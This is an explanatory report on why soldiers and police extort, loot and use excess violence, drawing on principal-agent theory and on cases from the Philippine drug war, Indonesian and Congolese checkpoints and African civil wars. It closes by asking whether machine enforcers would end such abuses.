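# Predation, looting and excess violence by soldiers and police, and whether machine enforcers would end them

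## Rulers, enforcers and the abuses at issue

Every government relies on people such as soldiers, police officers, secret policemen and sometimes militia members to apply force on its behalf. This report calls them enforcers, and calls the person or small group at the top who gives them orders the ruler. Enforcers have long used their position for their own ends. They engage in predation, which means taking money, goods, labour or sex from civilians who cannot safely refuse. They also use excess violence, meaning force beyond what the ruler would choose if he saw the case and bore all its consequences. Economists, political scientists and historians have studied why these abuses happen, how they harm rulers and when rulers profit from them. Whether the abuses would stop if machines did the enforcing is a newer question, and there is much less evidence on it.

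### The killing of Jee Ick-joo

On 18 October 2016, officers from the Philippine national police's anti-drugs group raided the home of Jee Ick-joo, a South Korean businessman, in Angeles City. They carried a fake arrest warrant that tied him to the drug trade. Human Rights Watch (2017), summarising a government investigation, wrote that the officers reportedly strangled Jee the same day, then two weeks later demanded US$100,000 from his family and got it. It can hardly have mattered to Jee that the warrant was fake, because the men were real police officers and resisting them would have meant resisting the state.

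Government policy had given the officers an opportunity for the raid. Rodrigo Duterte, president since June 2016, was waging a "war on drugs" and had promised that no policeman would go to jail for doing his job in it. Santos (2017), in *Philippine drug war continues*, reports that after seven months more than 2,000 suspects had died in police operations, allegedly after fighting back, and more than 3,600 people had died in vigilante-style killings. An officer could expect few questions about a drug raid or a dead suspect. Santos also cites an Amnesty International report alleging that police received up to $300 for each suspect they killed, whereas the ransom for Jee was more than 300 times that amount.

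Duterte gained nothing from the ransom and had much to lose, since South Korea was his country's biggest supplier of military hardware and sent a quarter of its tourists. Reuters reported in February 2017 that he called his security chiefs to the palace on 29 January and told them to disband every police anti-drug unit. Months of foreign criticism of the anti-drug campaign, which had by then killed more than 7,600 people, had not moved him. Officials told Reuters that he changed course less because of diplomacy than because the crime was so audacious: policemen had used his campaign as cover for a kidnapping and had killed the victim inside national police headquarters. The police were nevertheless back in the drug war by March.

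### The principal-agent problem

Suppose a homeowner hires a roofer by the day. The owner wants a sound roof, the roofer wants his wage for as little trouble as possible, and the owner cannot see from the ground how well the roofer is nailing. Economists call the owner the principal and the roofer the agent. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty one party has in getting another to act as it wishes when their aims differ and it cannot see everything the other does. Both conditions are necessary, because the owner would not need to watch a roofer who cared about the roof as much as he does, and he could refuse to pay for bad work if he could see every nail.

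Conflicting aims and limited oversight are both serious problems in armed forces. The political scientist Elisabeth Jean Wood (2018) points out in *Rape as a Practice of War* that combatants may want more or less violence than their commander does, or different kinds or victims, and that he never knows for certain what they are doing on the ground. Enforcers sometimes use less force than they are ordered to. On 8 October 1989 the East German leadership ordered its secret police, the Stasi, to arrest large numbers of people and hold them indefinitely. Dragu and Gieczewski (2024) recount in *Strength in Numbers?* that the local precincts ignored the order, which came shortly before the regime collapsed.

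Wood notes that the problem also recurs at every link of the chain of command. Ronald dela Rosa, the Philippine police chief, was Duterte's agent and also the principal of a very large number of officers. When the Jee case broke, he said he wanted to disappear from the world for shame at what his men had done (Placido 2017, *'Tokhang-for-ransom'*). Small slippages add up along such a chain. If each of four links passed on nine tenths of what it received from above (an invented figure), about two thirds of the ruler's intention would reach the street. Reports travel back up through the same people, and Dragu and Gieczewski observe that in autocracies, subordinates who fear punishment tend not to report failures.

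The roofer is a poor comparison in one respect, because an owner can dismiss a roofer more easily than a ruler can dismiss his police. The ruler has to find other police, and those he dismisses know how to use weapons. Duterte's substitute was a much smaller drug agency with help from the army, which may partly explain why the suspension was so short.

### Ordered, tolerated, forbidden or mistaken

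When an enforcer harms a civilian, the act can stand in one of four relations to what the ruler wanted.

- The ruler ordered it. In July 1937 the Soviet secret police, with the approval of Stalin's Politburo, issued Order 00447, which gave each region a quota of people to shoot and another of people to send to camps.
- He tolerated it, so that commanders neither ordered the abuse nor effectively forbade it. Rape by American soldiers in Vietnam was a tolerated practice of this kind on Wood's account: soldiers rarely reported one another, and commanders almost always failed to pursue charges.
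- He forbade it and could not stop it. Sexual assault within the American armed forces is against the rules and against the interests of the organisation, yet it has outlasted two decades of "zero tolerance" policies.
- It was an honest error. In July 2005 London police shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, because they took him for one of the men behind the previous day's failed bombings.

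The boundary between the middle two is unclear, because it depends on how hard a ruler must try before we can fairly say he could not stop the abuse. Wood herself counts the American barracks assaults as tolerated, since nobody consistently enforced the ban on them. Jee's death raises the same difficulty. Kidnapping for ransom was a crime in the Philippines throughout, but the government did little to prevent it until January 2017. José Antonio Custodio, a military historian whom Santos interviewed, faulted the government for making no serious attempt to curb a notoriously corrupt police force before turning it loose on the public.

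The four are even harder for an outsider to tell apart, because the resulting deaths can look the same. Separating them requires knowing what the ruler said, knew and was prepared to punish, and everyone who has that information also has a reason to distort it. Enforcers facing trial claim they were following orders, while rulers blame rogue officers or take care never to give a clear order. Even in the Jee case, where investigators soon had police suspects, dela Rosa suggested that a "Korean mafia" might have been involved, and two weeks later the head of his anti-kidnapping group blamed a Filipino crime syndicate instead, as the Philippine Daily Inquirer's *WHAT WENT BEFORE* records. Claims of honest error are disputed too. The inquest jury in the de Menezes case did not accept that the officer who fired had first shouted a warning.

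Wood argues that the result of violence does not establish its purpose. Observers often assume that it does, concluding that if mass rape empties a region, someone meant to empty it. Wood's own evidence suggests better tests. In the Vietnamese village of Son My, which includes the hamlet of My Lai, an American unit massacred several hundred villagers in 1968, and its men raped twenty or more women and girls. Soldiers told investigators that they had understood themselves to be under orders, or at least authorised, to kill. None said this about the rapes, though they had every reason to, which suggests that the rapes were not ordered. Army investigations of abuses elsewhere in Vietnam implicated every division in rape and other sexual abuse, but many platoons had no record of rape. This pattern is easier to explain if rape depended on each platoon's lieutenant and men than if it was ordered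 from the top.

Courts face the same problem with higher stakes. Duterte's trial at the International Criminal Court in The Hague opened on 30 November 2026, a decade after most of the alleged conduct began. The deputy prosecutor told the judges that Duterte was central to the killings and unapologetic about his aim of "neutralizing" alleged criminals, including by murder (Gavilan, *ICC deputy prosecutor*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty to all three counts (AFP, *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial*, 2026). He is the only defendant, though prosecutors say others were also behind the killings (AFP, *Duterte's alleged Philippines drug war 'co-perpetrators'*, 2026). Whether the killings were a crime against humanity depends on the number of dead, but also on their overall impact and how consistently they formed part of a wider campaign (Du, *When do murders become a 'crime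 against humanity'?*, 2026). The court must look at the pattern of killings to establish a policy, because any single death could have had some other cause.

### What enforcers want for themselves

A private aim is something an enforcer wants for himself or his unit that the ruler did not order. Six such aims account for most of the abuses at issue. The most obvious is money, taken as bribes, tolls or ransoms. Enforcers also take goods, from food to furniture, and sex. Some want revenge on an enemy who killed a friend or on a neighbour in an old quarrel. Others want status, which includes promotion, which may depend on a count of arrests or bodies, and standing among comrades, who may despise a man for hanging back. Fear also counts, although it is not a vice. A frightened soldier at a roadblock fires sooner than his ruler would want because waiting puts him at risk, while a mistaken shot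 harms someone else.

In *Agents of Atrocity*, Neil Mitchell (2004) bases his account of civil war on the difference between leaders' aims and those of their followers. He uses the English and Russian civil wars and the Arab-Israeli conflict to examine when leaders turn to atrocity and when they restrain it. He argues that leaders use violence out of strategic calculation or dogma, while followers have more selfish reasons, and their characteristic crimes are rape, looting and sadism. Calculated violence should therefore fall when it no longer benefits the leader, and selfish violence when someone monitors the followers. Mitchell still holds leaders responsible for their followers' conduct, since they can encourage, ignore or prevent it, and many give ambivalent orders to avoid blame.

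Some statistical evidence supports the distinction. Butler, Mitchell and Gluch (2007), in *Security Forces and Sexual Violence*, reasoned that sexual violence is the sort of abuse most likely to come from agents' own motives and to stay hidden, so it should be rarer where governments control their forces closely. They found this pattern in cross-country data for 2003, after adjusting for factors such as the size of the military and ethnic divisions. They call the support preliminary, which seems right, because the data cover a single year and victims often do not report the crime. Governments that control their police closely may also differ from the rest in other ways that matter.

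More basically, the split between calculating leaders and selfish followers leaves out how followers affect one another. Wood argues that recruits acquire new preferences from hazing, fear and the violence itself, and that many join in an abuse because their platoon expects it. She cites a study of former combatants in eastern Congo in which 44 per cent agreed at least "a bit" that harming others can be satisfying, and 40 per cent that once they had begun beating someone they found it hard to stop. Some of those men presumably did not have that preference when they enlisted. A ruler who screens out greedy or cruel recruits may therefore still produce cruel soldiers.

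### Politics and corruption

Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski (2019), in *Preventive Repression*, used a formal model to study how a security agency's private aims affect the safety of the ruler it serves. The agency is supposed to stop the ruler's opponents from organising, but it can exploit him in two ways. Through "politics" it uses its influence to claim a larger share of the rents he draws from power, for instance by extracting posts or budgets. Through "corruption" it collects rents of its own, say from bribes or smuggling, which do not reduce his.

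In the model, the ruler and the agency are both better off when the agency can exploit the ruler only through politics than when it can choose between politics and corruption. The ruler is also more likely to stay in power when politics is the only option. These results are surprising because one would expect the ruler to mind corruption less, since he is not the one paying, and the agency to prefer two options to one.

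Roughly, the agency gains a share of the ruler's income through politics, and that share lasts only as long as he stays in power. An agency that lives on it therefore has good reason to protect him, and he has reason to make it generous. Once corruption is available, the agency puts some of its effort into business that does nothing to protect him. More plots against him succeed, and the agency loses its share when he falls. The agency might gladly promise to give up corruption in return for better terms, but the ruler has no reason to offer them because he could not see whether it kept its word.

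Dragu and Gieczewski offer a simpler model in which one can do the sums. The ruler has wealth *W* and gives the agency a budget *B*. The agency spends *S* of this on protection and pockets the rest. The ruler survives with probability *αS*, where *α* is the agency's competence. If he falls, the agency loses a fraction *γ* of what it pocketed and keeps the remainder, perhaps in a foreign bank. It therefore chooses *S* to maximise (*B* − *S*)(1 − *γ* + *γαS*), which gives

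*S* = *B*/2 − (1 − *γ*)/(2*αγ*),

or zero where that is negative. Set *W* and *α* to 1 and let the ruler know how competent the agency is. If the agency would lose everything along with him (*γ* = 1), his best budget is 0.5, of which 0.25 goes on protection, and he survives with a probability of 25 per cent. If it can keep a fifth of its takings safe (*γ* = 0.8), his best budget rises to 0.625, while protection falls to 0.1875 and his chance of survival to just under 19 per cent. He pays more and gets less. The agency comes out ahead on these numbers, however, so they match only the ruler's half of the 2019 result. That corruption hurts the agency too seems to depend more on how one sets up the model.

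Both arguments are about incentives and include no measurements. The 2019 model may also understate the danger of soldiers' involvement in politics, which in the model only reduces the ruler's income. Real soldiers with political influence sometimes remove him. Svolik (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships*, found that soldiers took part in removing or installing roughly two of every three Latin American leaders between 1946 and 2008. A ruler might therefore think it worthwhile to let generals get rich on smuggling if that made them less likely to remove him. But the model probably understates the harm that corruption does to the ruler, because it assumes that corruption doesn't affect his own rents. The ransom for Jee, for example, put Duterte's relations with his main arms supplier at risk.

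### The question about machines

This account assumes that enforcers are people with wants of their own. David Hume, whom Svolik quotes, wrote that even a tyrant must have led his guards "like men, by their opinion". A machine enforcer is a remote-controlled, partly automated or autonomous system that identifies, restrains, injures or kills people for a ruler. Such a system would gain nothing from a ransom, so some expect that a ruler would not have to secure its loyalty either. But people would still write the warrants, maintain the equipment and choose the targets, and an officer who can forge a warrant for a raiding party can perhaps forge one for a drone. It remains an open question which abuses would disappear, which would pass to the people who run the machines, and whether a ruler could set the level of force correctly himself if his orders no longer passed through frightened, greedy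 or reluctant men.

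## Extortion at checkpoints

Money is the private aim outsiders can study most easily, because travellers hand it over openly at checkpoints. Soldiers and police set up checkpoints to look for weapons, rebels or overloaded trucks, but the power to stop traffic also lets them charge people to pass. Researchers have counted these payments in Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. How much travellers lose and what it would take to stop the practice depend a good deal on whether each officer collects for himself or a commander organises the collection.

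### A roadside payment

Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, describe how officers extorted money from truck drivers in 2005 and 2006 on the roads between Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, and the city of Medan. An officer flagged the truck down, although in 30 per cent of cases the driver stopped unprompted. The threat usually went unspoken. If the driver refused to pay, the officer might chase him, delay him or find a violation and write a ticket, which meant a court appearance and several lost days of work. Some drivers reported beatings for offering too little. So the driver offered 5,000 to 10,000 rupiah (US$0.55 to $1.10), in cash or as a packet or two of cigarettes. The officer usually took it without discussion, and held out for more in only 13 per cent of cases.

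The payment an officer gets depends on how much trouble he could cause. Payments were about 17 per cent higher when an officer had a gun on show, and each additional officer in sight added about 5 per cent. The evidence suggests that the gun itself raised the payments. If they were higher only because guns were more common on dangerous stretches, where drivers would pay more for security, then a gun at the next post along should also have predicted a higher payment at this one, and it had no effect.

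Olken and Barron's observers saw drivers pay at checkpoints 5,387 times, and the officer mentioned a specific violation on 21 of those occasions. A bribe to escape a fine requires an offence, or at least an accusation, so these payments were closer to extortion, or to a toll, than to bribery. Drivers could not avoid them by obeying the law.

Officers often cannot keep everything they collect. In *Roadblocks in Masisi and Walikale* (Murairi, Kubuya and colleagues, 2023), a traffic policeman in Goma, in eastern Congo, says that every agent on his road had to send the commander $50 a week or lose his post to someone who would. An officer who owes this payment can't easily let people through for free, even if he wants to. At a river crossing on the way to one tin mine, collectors charge a fixed 11,000 Congolese francs on each 50-kilogram bag of ore. Of this, 3,500 go to the mining cooperatives,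 3,500 to the landowners, 2,000 to mining officials and the mining police, and 2,000 to the army, whose soldiers do not staff the crossing.

### Why many posts take too much

Olken and Barron build on an idea of the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, that corrupt officials set prices much as firms do. A simple example shows what follows when there are many of them on one road. Let *q* be the share of possible trips that people still make and *P* the total of all the fees along the way, and suppose that

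*q* = 1 − *P*.

Everyone travels when there are no fees, and nobody does when the fees add up to 1. A single post charging *p* earns *p*(1 − *p*). It earns the most, 0.25, at *p* = 0.50, when half the traffic disappears.

Now put *n* posts on the road, each setting its own fee. If the others together charge *R*, a post charging *p* earns *p*(1 − *R* − *p*). Its best fee satisfies 1 − *R* − 2*p* = 0. Since the posts are all alike, *R* = (*n* − 1)*p*, and substituting this gives

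*p* = 1/(*n* + 1).

| Posts | Fee at each | Total fee | Traffic left | Earnings of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 9% | 0.08 |

Each of the ten posts charges less than the single post would, but their combined fees deter nearly all traffic, and together they collect a third as much money. This happens because an officer who raises his fee keeps all of the extra money, while the other posts bear most of the loss from reduced traffic.

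The officers would earn more if they agreed on lower fees, but such an agreement is hard to keep. Suppose three posts each cut their fee from 0.25 to one sixth. The total falls to 0.50, traffic recovers to half its level without fees, and each post earns 0.083 instead of 0.063. But any one of them can now raise its fee to one third and earn 0.111, leaving the other two with 0.056 each, less than they earned before the agreement. The agreement therefore needs someone who can punish cheating, such as a commander with authority over all three posts. He would set the total at 0.50, so travellers would be better off than when the posts set their fees separately.

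In the model, closing posts also helps travellers less than one would expect. Cutting the number of posts from ten to three lowers the total fee only from 0.91 to 0.75, because each remaining post charges more.

The formula's numbers are too extreme to take literally. With twenty posts it leaves less than 5 per cent of the traffic, yet trucks in Aceh kept running though they passed twenty posts on an average trip. Olken and Barron suggest that officers may hold their fees down for fear of a political backlash that would close every post. The model is worth testing on its predictions about direction, which are that fewer posts mean a higher fee at each and a lower total.

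### Trucks in Aceh

To test them, Olken and Barron had local observers ride along on 304 truck trips between November 2005 and July 2006. Drivers usually travel with an assistant, so the observers did not stand out. They saw more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station attendants. Illegal payments of all kinds, including fees for armed convoys and protection money paid to a criminal organisation, came to about $40 a trip, or 13 per cent of its cost. This was more than the driver and his assistant earned.

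Drivers whom the researchers only interviewed, at about the same time, reported bribes more than twice as large as those recorded by the observers who rode along, perhaps because drivers want bigger allowances from their bosses. The observers' sample is also limited, because it covers only firms willing to take an observer.

A peace agreement in August 2005 ended a 30-year civil war between the Indonesian government and Acehnese separatists and created a natural experiment. By January 2006 the government had withdrawn 31,690 soldiers and police from Aceh but none from the neighbouring province of North Sumatra, which the same roads cross. On the western route, the number of posts per trip fell from about 31 to between two and three in Aceh and stayed at about 12 in North Sumatra. If officers in North Sumatra had been charging a customary fee, the withdrawal from Aceh should not have changed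 what they charged.

Bribes at the remaining posts went up. Olken and Barron estimate an elasticity of the average bribe with respect to the number of posts on the route of between −0.54 and −0.81, so a 10 per cent fall in posts raised the bribe at each remaining one by about 6 to 9 per cent. From their most cautious estimate, they calculate that an 80 per cent cut in posts, from 90 before the withdrawal to 18 after it, reduced drivers' total payments at checkpoints by only 51 per cent.

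It is less clear that the officers at each post set their fees independently. A single boss would keep the total fee constant however many posts he had, so the elasticity of the fee per post with respect to the number of posts would be exactly −1, and most of the estimates are too imprecise to rule this out. A second comparison, within Aceh, is more helpful. As troops left a district, the total cost of crossing it fell, but proportionally less than the number of posts. If a district commander had fixed the total, it would not have changed, so this suggests that officers set their own prices while taking their neighbours' prices into account.

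A post's position on the route also affected the size of the bribe. Suppose a completed trip is worth 1 to the driver, and each officer can bargain for a share *a* of whatever is at stake when the truck reaches him. The last officer gets *a*. The officer before him bargains over only 1 − *a*, because the driver knows he will lose *a* at the next post, so that officer gets *a*(1 − *a*). If *a* were one half, the first of two posts would take 0.25 and the second 0.50. The observers rode in both directions, so Olken and Barron could compare bribes at the same post early and late in a trip. On the western route, bribes rose by 16 per cent from the start of the trip to the end. They found no clear pattern on the northeastern route, possibly because it passes through other cities and officers could not tell which trucks were going all the way.

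In a few places officials coordinated their extortion. Before leaving Medan for Aceh, a driver could buy a dated coupon from a criminal organisation for about $16. At the Gebang weigh station he then paid a flat $5.50, however overloaded his truck was, while a driver without a coupon paid about $18.50 plus $1.20 for each ton of excess weight beyond the first ten. This made extreme overloading cheap, although the damage a truck does to a road rises with roughly the fourth power of its weight. On the road between Jakarta and Bandung, in Java, truckers paid most of their extortion money in monthly instalments to police officials and allied gangs, and little at the roadside. Olken and Barron suggest that officials there may have centralised the payments to stop individual posts from overcharging.

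### Quotas in Kinshasa

In Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, traffic police commanders organised the extortion of drivers. *The Real State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, Titeca and colleagues, 2024), based on three years of fieldwork, found that the agency's revenue was five times what it raised in fines, and that a coalition of street agents, their managers and judicial police officers produced this revenue by scheming to extort drivers. The paper's 2022 draft contains much of the detail.

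Every morning in 2015 a station commander phoned the leader of each team of agents and told him how many drivers to bring in that day. The quota averaged 6.5 drivers for a team of four. The agents were unarmed, so they climbed into cars and took the keys, the licence or the radio. At the station, the judicial officer, the only person who could bring a formal charge, negotiated a bribe in exchange for not doing so. The driver's best defence was to phone a "protector", typically a senior police or army officer, but taxi drivers seldom had one. Among drivers who paid a bribe, those with a protector paid $15 on average and the rest paid $24.

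In return for filling the quota, the agents could collect small tolls for themselves in the street, about 50 cents from a taxi or minibus. A commander could not dismiss an agent, but he could withhold the vest the man needed for work or move him to a "sterile" junction with few cars. Commanders in turn paid their superiors, and three quarters of the commanders admitted doing so. An average station took in about $3,000 a month in fines, $4,450 in street bribes and $7,670 in bribes on its own premises. After payments to superiors, the commander and his two judicial officers each made about $2,600 a month, while the commander's official wage was $103.

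The police often summoned vehicle owners to the station to settle, because many drivers had no cash on them and owners did not believe their drivers' stories about bribes. The station was also safer, since agents who took large sums in the street risked arrest by other authorities. Without these problems, a commander might have found it simpler to let his agents extort freely and take a cut.

To measure how the quotas affected the city's traffic, the researchers asked commanders to cut quotas by at least half for particular teams on randomly chosen days, and paid the commanders for the bribes they would lose. *Data and Code for "The Real State"*, the archive released with the published article, describes an experiment covering eight stations, 15 intersections and 337 team-days. Commanders complied about two thirds of the time. According to the draft, on days when the researchers requested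 a cut, an intersection had 0.26 hours with an accident instead of 0.81, and 1.12 hours with a traffic jam instead of 1.47. Agents tried to seize fewer drivers and spent 36 minutes a day away from their intersections on escorts, down from 49.

The size of the total effect is uncertain. The draft attributed 65 per cent of traffic jams and almost all accidents at these intersections to the quota scheme. In allAfrica's *Kinshasa's Traffic Cops Run an Extortion Scheme*, a later summary for general readers, four of the researchers put the share of jams at 40 per cent and call the estimate suggestive rather than conclusive. Any such figure involves extrapolation, because the experiment reduced quotas without abolishing them. Still, traffic police acting on their commanders' instructions were apparently causing a good part of the congestion.

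The quotas also weakened the traffic code. In the later summary, the researchers say that no third party could have verified 82 per cent of the allegations. A missing licence is easy to check, but a "dangerous manoeuvre" is the agent's word against the driver's. According to the draft, when a quota rose by one driver, unverifiable allegations increased six times as much as verifiable ones. Drivers had less reason to obey the rules, because an agent short of his quota might seize them anyway, and some looked for a protector instead.

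Olken and Barron, who studied Aceh, warn that attacking corruption at the top could raise bribes if just as many officers keep collecting with nobody to restrain them. Sánchez de la Sierra and colleagues, who studied Kinshasa, instead want reformers to target the managers. Both may be right about their own case. When commanders in Kinshasa lowered the quota, total bribe revenue fell and the agents did not make up the difference in the street, presumably because drivers still lacked cash and agents still could not charge anyone. In Aceh, the officers at the roadside already had everything they needed to collect bribes.

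Sánchez de la Sierra and colleagues also suggest in the draft that better traffic infrastructure would reduce the harm, since junctions could then run without agents. Traffic lights might well ease the jams, but the commander could still have drivers brought in, and the judicial officer could still invent a charge.

### Roadblocks in eastern Congo

Away from the capital, in the provinces of North and South Kivu, soldiers, police, chiefs and rebels all tax the roads. Schouten, Murairi and Kubuya Batundi mapped 798 roadblocks there in *Everything that moves will be taxed* (2017), a study for the International Peace Information Service (IPIS), a research institute in Antwerp, and the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS). State agents, or groups that the state tolerated such as mining cooperatives, were present at 569 of them. The army was at 379, and rebels and other armed groups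 were at 174. The researchers classed only 45 roadblocks as military deployments against an enemy, while at 513 the operators charged people for passing.

The same institutes and a Congolese partner organisation returned to Masisi and Walikale, two territories of North Kivu, in early 2023. Murairi and colleagues found 110 roadblocks there, compared with 134 in 2017. The apparent decline is misleading because M23, a rebel movement, was advancing through the area and many roads were too dangerous to visit. The researchers think the true number was considerably higher. The army was present at 44 per cent of the posts, about the same share as six years earlier. Armed groups were present at 36 per cent, up from 16 per cent, and soldiers shared 11 posts near the front with local fighters.

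Most posts had more than one operator. Murairi and colleagues observe that once one group sets up a barrier, others come and add their own charges, so a traveller may meet several independent collectors at the same barrier. The number of posts on a map therefore understates the model's *n*.

The burden is heaviest on people with little to sell. A farmer who walks to market with 20 kilograms of beans may lose a kilogram at each post. The nine roadblocks between Goma and Masisi cost a traveller $20 to $25 in 2023, about a month's earnings for much of the rural population. Transporters and traders said that payments at roadblocks made up 25 to 50 per cent of transport costs. Their estimate may be too high, given how much drivers in Aceh exaggerated, but Congolese roads had more kinds of collector and an active war, so the share could have been higher than in Aceh.

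Tolls could be high even where a single group controlled the road. M23 charged a large truck $1,000 and three bags of potatoes to pass, while government posts usually took $20 to $50. A group that controls a road has reason to keep tolls low only if it expects to profit from later traffic, and a rebel force in the middle of an offensive can't be sure of holding the road for long.

### Extortion or taxation

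Some roadblock payments fund local projects or protection. Chiefs have a customary right to collect money for such projects, and the Congolese traffic police may legally levy road taxes, though the army may not. Schouten and colleagues accept that people may regard even illegal charges as legitimate where unpaid soldiers or rebels have informally agreed to protect them in return.

In 2017 the road through Kahuzi-Biega National Park had 13 barriers, and robbers often kidnapped or killed travellers on it. Transporters negotiated with the army in 2021, and by 2023 there were 34 barriers, 32 of them the army's. At most of these the soldiers use no rope. Motorcycle passengers throw each group of soldiers a 100-franc note as they ride by, a total of 3,200 francs for the whole crossing. Road users told Murairi and colleagues that attacks had become much rarer, and one said the charge "has become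 a habit for passersby".

Some transporters suspected that the soldiers collecting the notes had taken part in the ambushes. Murairi and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's distinction between a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, and a stationary one, who leaves his victims enough to be worth taxing again. Soldiers who give up ambushes for a toll have become stationary bandits, and most travellers would prefer the toll to the ambushes. The uniform fee suggests that the 32 posts were not setting prices independently, since one would expect independent posts to charge higher and more varied fees.

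Verweijen, Hoffmann and Muzalia, in *Roadblocks at the rhythm of the country*, treat a roadblock encounter as a kind of performance in which the agent who demands payment and the traveller who hands it over together produce public authority. On this view, a motorcyclist who throws soldiers a banknote without being asked is avoiding trouble and also helping to establish that soldiers are people one pays. This would explain why so many encounters are uneventful, and why a charge can outlast the danger that first justified it.

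But paying without protest is poor evidence of consent when refusal is dangerous. At three posts in Masisi, an armed group beat people who would not pay 1,000 francs. At other posts, the operators took travellers' phones or ignition keys. Some operators charged people from other ethnic groups more than locals. The park toll costs as much as most people need to live on for a day, and nobody has counted those who stay at home because of it. Schouten and colleagues conclude that the charges at most roadblocks far exceed what the operators need to do their work.

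Travellers often avoid paying when they can. The traffic police at one post go home at 5.30 p.m., and some motorists wait in nearby villages until the police have left, then drive on in the dark along unlit roads.

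## Looting as a substitute for pay

Soldiers who run a toll post usually leave travellers something to sell the following week, while looters take whatever they can carry. A ruler who cannot pay his army's wages may let his soldiers loot. For a while this suits both sides, because he keeps troops he could not otherwise afford and they get goods he could not have bought for them. Civilians lose their property, and they are often the ruler's own taxpayers.

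### The bargain and its costs

Suppose a soldier will serve for $100 a month and the ruler has only $40 to give him (invented figures). If the soldier expects to seize goods worth another $60 to him, he stays. His victims probably lose much more than $60, because a soldier sells a stolen sewing machine for a fraction of its price, and the tailor who owned it can no longer earn a living or pay tax. The ruler saves $60 now but loses tax revenue later. If enough people flee, he also loses the harvests they would have grown.

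Loot also changes how an army fights. A soldier who lives on what he seizes has reason to stop and loot the first full warehouse, and little reason to risk his life for ground with nothing to take. Men who enlist for loot may leave when it runs out. Units have reason to quarrel, since whatever one leaves behind will go to the next. These effects follow from the incentives, but researchers have measured the harm to civilians much better than the harm to discipline.

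### Why a leader might loot his own side

The economist Jean-Paul Azam has twice modelled looting as a substitute for pay. *Looting and Conflict between Ethnoregional Groups* (Azam 2002) models two leaders at war, each of whom assigns some soldiers to fight and others to loot the other side's civilians. Neither leader can borrow enough to pay his men, so loot makes up the difference. When raiders take one side's crops, farming becomes less attractive and that side's farmers will join their own army for lower pay. Their leader can then afford more soldiers to loot the other side. Looting by each side encourages looting by the other, and in equilibrium there is too much of it.

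That model does not explain why armies in Sierra Leone and the two Congos also robbed the people they claimed to be fighting for. Azam (2004), in *On Thugs and Heroes*, suggests that a leader may do this to keep wages down. Let each farmer grow 1 unit of food, and let raiders from his own side rob him with probability *q* and take a share *δ* of his crop. A man is indifferent between farming and soldiering when the soldier's wage is

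*w* = 1 − *δq*.

For example, a group has 100 men, its leader needs 20 fighters, and *δ* is one half. Without raids, he pays each fighter 1, or 20 in total, and the other 80 men grow 80 units. If he turns 40 of those 80 into raiders, enough to rob each of the remaining 40 farmers, the wage falls to 0.5. The raiders bring in 20 units and cost 20 in wages, while the fighters now cost 10 instead of 20, so the leader is 10 units better off. His people's total income, including wages, falls from 100 to 50.

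With these numbers, he will order the raids only if he values a unit of his people's income at less than a fifth of a unit of his own. If he needed 40 fighters, he would save 20 and would order raids even if he cared nearly twice as much about his people. Azam concludes that a leader's character alone does not determine whether he orders raids. Raiding is also more likely where extra fighters do more to win the war, and where the group is small, so that the army is a larger share of it.

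The model assumes that a farmer who has lost his crop can only join his own side's army. A real farmer might join the enemy, which would make the raids much less attractive to the leader. The model also implies that humanitarian relief discourages raiding, provided it reaches the farmer, because a farmer who gets food aid after a raid will not enlist for so little. Blouin and Pallage (2009), in *Warlords, Famine and Food Aid*, assume instead that warlords seize a fraction of all aid and feed their soldiers with it. In their model aid never makes an army larger, but it can give a warlord a reason to leave more people hungry, since hungry civilians attract aid.

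### Loot or terror

Soldiers may also attack civilians to drive them away. Guerrillas hide among villagers and get food from them, so a government can weaken a rebellion by emptying the countryside. *Violence Against Civilians in Civil Wars* (Azam and Hoeffler 2002) compares this explanation with looting. If soldiers loot because their pay is short, a government with more money should have less violent soldiers, but if the government uses terror as a military tactic, more money should pay for more of it.

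Nobody counts attacks on civilians reliably across many wars, so Azam and Hoeffler used the number of refugees as a proxy. The 2001 working-paper version of their study covers people from 22 African countries who had sought refuge elsewhere in Africa, in years between 1970 and 1999. The main regression has 462 observations, each for one country in one year. It adjusts for war in that year and the year before, the previous year's number of refugees, democracy and farm output. Countries that received more development aid had more refugees, as the terror explanation predicts.

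The evidence is weak, however. If aid made no difference, a result this strong would still turn up about 8 times in 100. In a smaller sample that adds exports of primary commodities such as oil and minerals, the estimated effect of aid becomes negative and statistically insignificant. Higher exports are associated with more refugees, which Azam and Hoeffler take as evidence of terror because exports also fund governments. Donors may send more aid to countries whose people are already fleeing, and looting, like terror, makes people flee. A government could also combine terror and looting by sending unpaid soldiers to clear a district and letting them keep what they find.

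Whether soldiers attack civilians for loot or to terrorize them matters for policy, because money for soldiers' wages should reduce looting but would make a campaign of terror easier to afford. Azam and Hoeffler suggest that donors who care more about civilians than about fighters should cut funding to governments at war. Their results seem too fragile to support this as a general rule, and it would be bad advice where soldiers loot because they haven't been paid.

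### Bandits who stay and bandits who leave

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), Olson based his distinction between roving and stationary bandits on his reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but also suppressed bandits. Most people there apparently preferred him to a roving bandit known as White Wolf. A stationary bandit has a monopoly on theft in one place, so he collects more over time if he leaves people a reason to keep producing and protects them from other thieves.

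How much a ruler takes depends on how long he expects to stay in power. Suppose a cow is worth $100 and yields $10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last 20 years does better by taxing the owner, since he will collect $200. One who expects to last three years would collect only $30, so he does better by taking the cow. Olson writes that an autocrat with no reason to consider future output becomes a roving bandit, even if he stays in one place.

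Secure rulers are not always restrained either. *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson treats the settled ruler as something like a profit-maximising firm, and offers Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Both held power for decades and did enormous damage to the people they taxed. Olson's argument probably holds better for armed groups that mainly want money.

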